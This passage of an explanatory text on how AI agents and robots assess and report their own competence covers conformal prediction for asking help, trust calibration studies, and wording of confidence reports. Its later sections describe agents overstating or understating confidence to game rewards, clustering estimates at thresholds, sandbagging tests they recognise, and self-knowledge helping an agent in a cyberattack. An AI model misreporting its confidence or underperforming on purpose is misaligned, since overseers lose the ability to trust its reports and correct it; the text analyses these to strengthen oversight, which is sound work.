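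A language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and its probability for each letter serves as that option's score. These scores may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo sets its threshold from examples:

1. Collect tasks at random from the kind of work the robot will do, and have a person mark the correct option in each.
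2. For each task, calculate 1 minus the score of the correct option.
3. Sort these N values and pick the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable error rate. Call it q̂.
4. On a new task, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.
5. If one listed option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person to choose.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, q̂ is the 341st smallest value. If it is 0.93, the robot keeps options that score at least 0.07. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks for help. For a new task from the same source, the robot keeps the correct option with a probability of at least 341/401, or 85%, by the same ranking argument as for the alarm threshold in *FailureSpot*.

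That figure is an average over all the example sets the researchers might have drawn. With 400 examples, Ren and colleagues have to aim for about 89% to be 99% sure that their particular set gives at least 85%. Labelling that many examples took them 1.5 hours for tasks with a single decision and 4 hours for tasks with several.

### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo's guarantee covers choosing the right plan, provided the person gives correct help, but not carrying it out. In a real office kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose correct plans in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

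The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the tasks the robot does alone. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials and had a wrong plan in 13%. If all the wrong plans had come from trials without help, 39% of its unaided plans would have been wrong. An owner therefore can't use the 85% as p in the acceptance rule.

A poor model can meet the target by constantly asking for help. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters, the system still met the target, but the help rate rose to 86%. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) started with a small model that kept all six possible actions at every step, so it always needed help. Ordinary training reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps at a 95% target. Adding a penalty for keeping a wrong action alongside the correct one reduced it further to 9.7%, and raised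 the share of missions completed without help from 41% to 50%.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the method to robots that may be unable to do what the user wants. The robot samples ten possible action sequences and predicts their results with a world model. A vision-language model describes the results and compares them with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a physical correction and learns from it. In a task with cups, people intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions of the predicted results are accurate, so an error in the world model can invalidate the guarantee.

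### Long tasks and new conditions

Errors accumulate over a task if the threshold is set for single decisions. A robot that keeps the correct option 95% of the time at each step will keep it at all of ten independent steps only 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues instead treat each whole task as one calibration example and use the lowest score that a correct option received at any step. A threshold based on these scores covers all the steps together, but it makes the robot ask more questions. In a food-sorting task with a 75% target, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The calibration examples also assume that earlier steps went correctly, so dropping an item can put the robot in a situation they don't cover.

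As with failure detectors, the guarantee no longer applies when new tasks differ from the calibration examples. In a new café, the correct option might score at least 0.07 in only 60% of tasks. If the model is confidently wrong, the only option left is often a wrong one, and the robot acts on it without asking.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing how a model is configured when it runs can also break the calibration, even if the tasks stay the same. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of learning because the robot's actions have changed.

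Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, proposes a remedy for changes that the agent can measure, such as heavier traffic. A generative model produces synthetic examples for the current traffic density, and the agent recalibrates on them, allowing for errors in the generative model. The method can't help with unmeasured changes.

Calibration sometimes holds when conditions change, even though nothing guarantees that it will. Wang and colleagues calibrated their planner on keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Its plans were correct in 98% of missions, above the 95% target. But the new missions may have been easier, since the grid was much smaller and the planner needed less help.

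### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it decides | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and help thresholds | A calibrated probability of success, and values for success, failure and help | Whether this task is worth attempting alone | The probability is too high, or the costs are wrong |
| Competence-aware system | Repeated feedback from a consistent person, and a model of the task | How much human involvement each action needs | The person misjudges the agent, or the agent can't observe what matters to the person |
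| Conformal prediction | Labelled examples from the same kind of task, and scores for each option | Whether the agent can narrow the options to one | Tasks, settings or the agent itself have changed |

A new agent with no supervisor and no labelled examples can use only the thresholds, perhaps with a probability estimated by simulation. Conformal prediction suits an agent that receives many similar instructions, since a few hours of labelling can cover them all. A competence-aware system takes longer to learn but uses feedback that people already give while supervising.

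A system can also combine these methods. The café robot could use conformal prediction to identify the can the customer means, then compare its 0.78 chance of picking up that can with the help threshold. Because 0.78 is below the threshold, the robot would ask for help even if the instruction were clear.

All of these methods depend on the person who answers. Ren and colleagues assume that this person always helps correctly, and the simple help threshold assumes that help always succeeds. A competence-aware system whose supervisor approves every request without checking it will learn to stop asking.

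## What reported estimates do for trust and oversight

People who supervise an agent usually read its reports, form an opinion of it, and decide whether to step in; they rarely calculate a threshold for doing so. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour that also depends on workload, time and the person's confidence in their own skill, so it may not match their trust in the agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* gives the example of a worker who thinks an agent is highly accurate but keeps a task because it is personally meaningful.

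Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, where people rely on a machine in conditions it can't handle. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

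Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular robots or tasks. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust follows changes in ability (a relative of the resolution term in the Brier score). If a café owner trusts a robot with a 40% chance of success about as much as one with a 90% chance, the owner's trust has poor resolution. Trust should also be specific, so that the owner can rely on the robot for cans and keep it away from soup. A good report will therefore often lower trust, and a rise in average trust in an experiment isn't enough to show that the report helped.

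### Supervisors who read a robot's confidence

Israelsen and colleagues summarise a study in which 255 people recruited online supervised their doughnut truck. Participants looked at random delivery maps and decided whether to authorise or cancel each run. Some saw the truck's outcome assessment, its solver quality or both, translated into words, and a control group saw neither. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught a truck they had approved, and lost a little for cancelling.

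People who saw both ratings completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust. Because the deliveries were difficult, Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small increase in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration. They may be right, but trust would also have risen only slightly if the reports had barely affected it, so the better decisions are stronger evidence of calibration than the change in trust.

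*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* had 155 people each guide a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could drive by hand, let the robot drive, or abort. Before some tasks, the robot announced that its confidence in reaching the goal was "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". The robot based these ratings on its simulations for some participants and picked them at random for others, and nobody told the participants which kind they had.

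Each task started with 5 points. A failure lost all 5, an abort lost 3, and each move by hand lost 0.1. Letting the robot drive was therefore better than aborting if its chance of success was above 40%, and driving 30 moves by hand lost as many points as aborting.

People failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no reports, but they also aborted more tasks, so some of the avoided failures were probably tasks they gave up. The effect was modest. The paper gives an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, but its test statistic and 904 task runs imply about 0.15. The test also treats those runs as independent, although each participant contributed several.

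Participants given informed reports said they trusted the robot's capability and reliability slightly more, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability). How well the robot drove affected trust far more. Participants whose robot drove well rated it at least one standard deviation higher than participants whose robot made a random move half the time.

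The most important result for oversight is that participants tended to respond to the robot's confidence reports even when the reports were random. They took the controls more when it reported bad confidence and left it alone more when it reported good confidence. Since people tend to act on a report whether or not it is accurate, its accuracy determines whether the change in reliance helps.

*'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) summarizes an online navigation study more positively, reporting better performance, better-informed choices of who should drive, and increased trust. Israelsen and colleagues also cite a test on a physical robot with similar findings. Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers and from short tasks, and the later method of reassessing after a surprise has been demonstrated with a human supervisor only on a small scale.

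### People rarely notice a wrong number

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to AI advice when the AI's stated confidence is consistently too high or too low. In the first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

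Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Random guessing among the three possible descriptions would have been right slightly more often. Most participants thought the AI's stated confidence was about right, and trust hardly differed between the groups.

The AI's help still raised people's accuracy by only about 7 percentage points when it was overconfident or underconfident, compared with 12 when its confidence was calibrated. Overconfidence led people to adopt more wrong advice, raising the misuse rate from 28% to 41%, while underconfidence led them to reject more correct advice, raising the disuse rate from 73% to 83%.

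Blaming the participants would be unfair, because few users keep a record long enough to detect a success rate overstated by ten percentage points. A user would need the results of about 110 answers to distinguish a true rate of 70% from a stated 80%, with a 5% risk of rejecting an accurate estimate and an 80% chance of detecting the overstated one.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on every practice task. About three-quarters recognised the problem. Participants followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also trusted its predictions less, though these were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its correct advice. Their final results did not improve. Developers would probably help users more by correcting the AI's stated confidence before showing it than by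 adding a warning that it is inaccurate.

### Choosing the words

Norton and colleagues propose separate measures for the robot's self-assessment, its communication and the human's understanding. Separate measures are useful because the robot can communicate a sound estimate badly, or the human can misunderstand it.

Verbal labels can easily make an estimate sound better than it is. A policy that misses its standard 19 times in 20 can still have an outcome indicator of 2/3. The grid study's scale labels that value "good" confidence, which the researchers explained to participants as the robot believing it "will exceed user expectations". *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* used a different scale two years later, on which the same value would count as "very good".

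More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make readers more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of a language model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading behind each uncertain word.

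The shading made people agree with the model more often. The single score and the diagram did not change how often people agreed with it, but made them less sure of their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided, so they relied on the model's reported estimates in place of an outside check. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

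Villavicencio and colleagues took the word scores from the model's probabilities and got the other two by asking the model, so their experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effects of the method and the display. They chose this design because real products would differ in the same ways.

An agent can also signal doubt through its actions, such as asking a question. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) examined language-model agents under pressure from a user. The agents' stated confidence was mostly between 83 and 99 even on wrong answers, which made it useless for sorting questions by difficulty. They asked a clarifying question in 18.6% of neutral conversations, but in only 9.1% of conversations where the user backed an answer with a citation. An overseer who took the lack of questions as a sign of confidence would partly be measuring how the user had argued.

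*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists the choice between numbers, categories and such behaviour as an open problem. It also raises the question of whether people would judge agents better from measured reliability than from the agents' own statements. Until someone runs those comparisons, the only way to argue for a particular wording is to compare what each one leaves out.

- One number is quick to read, but 90% from ten runs looks the same as 90% from a thousand.
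- A range shows how much evidence there is, but only for the conditions of the test.
- A reason, such as "the planner had too little time", helps if the reader can do something about it.
- A failure condition helps someone decide when to step in, provided the condition is one they can recognise.

The café robot succeeded 40 times out of 40 in daylight and 5 times out of 10 in the evening. Reporting those counts is more useful than reporting "90%" or "very good confidence", because the owner can see when to watch the robot and how little evidence there is from evenings.

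Capability models consist of such conditions, and users have tried an early kind. *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024) reports that people answered questions faster and more accurately when given descriptions of discovered capabilities rather than of the agent's basic actions. That version did not cover random outcomes. QACE does, and Verma compares it with GLIB but mentions no user test of it.

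The difference matters because probabilities are harder to use than conditions. A reader of the café robot's description would have to combine 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over several retries and three items to learn that the robot clears a full table less than half the time. I expect few people would do that in their heads, so the description should probably also state the chance of completing the whole task.

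### Errors the agent shares with its own assessment

Israelsen and Ahmed argue that a robot's self-trust is useful only if it reflects how well the robot's models, data and assumptions fit the task. An overseer usually can't tell from the robot's report whether it does.

If the café robot's model doesn't account for its worn gripper, the robot will repeat the same error when the overseer asks for another estimate. The overseer learns more from a single real pick-up, because the result depends on the actual gripper.

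Israelsen and colleagues' framework provides some protection against this. A low rating for model quality casts doubt on the outcome assessment, which depends on the model. An outside evaluator also sets the standard, so the agent can't lower it to look better. They accept that both safeguards are limited.

### Reasons to misreport

So far the errors have been honest ones. Israelsen and colleagues also point out that an agent could exploit loopholes in its reward function to look competent, and that designers could cause this by accident. A small calculation shows how. Suppose training penalises an agent's stated chance c by the squared error of the Brier score, but adds a bonus of b × c because users prefer an agent that sounds sure. If the true chance is p, the expected reward is highest at

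c = p + b/2

With a bonus of 0.2, the agent therefore learns to overstate its chances by ten percentage points. If it earned the bonus for reporting low chances instead, perhaps because capable agents face more restrictions, b would be negative and the agent would learn to understate them. The agent can learn either bias without intending to deceive.

A constant shift in the estimates is easy to correct using past results, but a threshold does more damage. Suppose the owner assigns a task only when the agent states at least 90%, and getting the task is worth 0.04 on the same scale. The agent then does best by stating exactly 90% whenever the true chance of success is between 70% and 90%, so the owner can no longer tell those tasks apart. A cluster of estimates at or just above the threshold is therefore worth investigating.

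Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, affects tests as well as stated estimates. Researchers have shown that language models can fail questions on purpose when their instructions or surroundings give them a reason to, and that models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Together, these findings weaken the assumption that behaviour in a test matches behaviour elsewhere, though neither establishes how often a deployed agent sandbags unprompted.

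An agent may also fail unintentionally at a task it can do, because the prompt was unclear, a tool was missing or the time limit was too short. Failing a test is evidence of inability only if the agent had good instructions, the right equipment and every reason to try.

More runs in the same set-up can't rule out an ability that the set-up may be suppressing. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and would succeed in half its runs if it had the ability and could use it. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the set-up suppresses the ability completely. After ten failures, the chance that the agent has the ability is 9.2%, and after a million it is still 9.1%. Repeated failures in a second set-up, with its own independent 10% chance of suppression, would lower that to about 1%. But if the agent underperforms in anything it recognises as a test, the second set-up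 adds much less evidence because it shares the first one's flaw.

### Why overseers should still ask

An agent can assess itself before every task, including tasks no evaluator has thought of, using far fewer resources than a set of real trials. It may also be the only one able to notice a problem. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* starts from the example of an operator at a distant command centre whose vehicle can see local obstacles but lacks the bandwidth to send everything it sees. The vehicle can still send a short warning.

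The credibility of a report also depends on what the agent has to gain. An admission of doubt is more credible than an assurance if the agent benefits from being trusted, but less credible if it benefits from seeming weak.

This suggests using self-reports to add checks and never to remove them. Suppose an overseer inspects a random 20% of runs and so catches 20% of failures. If the agent flags half of its failures and the overseer inspects those as well, the overseer catches 60%. If the agent flags nothing, the overseer still catches 20%. Dropping the random inspections would save effort, but then the overseer would catch no failures if the agent flagged nothing. The drop in web searches that Villavicencio and colleagues found suggests that people may stop making independent checks without deciding to.

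Better self-knowledge can also reduce safety. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to carry out a cyberattack, where a failed step can lead to detection. An agent that can predict which steps will fail can avoid them, which makes it more useful to the attacker. They argue that poor self-knowledge currently limits several risks from misaligned agents too, and that this could change quickly.

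I think this is a good reason to measure an agent's self-knowledge but a weak reason to limit it. The café owner and the attacker want the same skill, and an agent without it causes accidents in ordinary work every day. But when an agent's forecasts improve markedly, an overseer should treat that as a change in what the agent can do and repeat any safety tests whose results depended on its clumsiness.

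### Checks from outside

According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA, the American defence research agency, required developers in its Competency Aware Machine Learning programme to specify how they would measure whether an assessment covers every influence on competency, gets the effect of each one right, predicts the level of competency accurately, and describes a level that the agent then maintains. Measuring the last two requires results from real or simulated tasks, so a persuasive report is not enough.

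The companies that build the most capable language models hold much of the information needed for such checks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The value of these promises depends on how much access they give. An evaluator who receives only the company's own test results inherits any flaws in them. One who can choose the tasks, change the prompts and tools, and run the agent independently can look for abilities that the company's set-up missed. Records of ordinary use would help most with agents that recognise tests, because the evaluator could compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.
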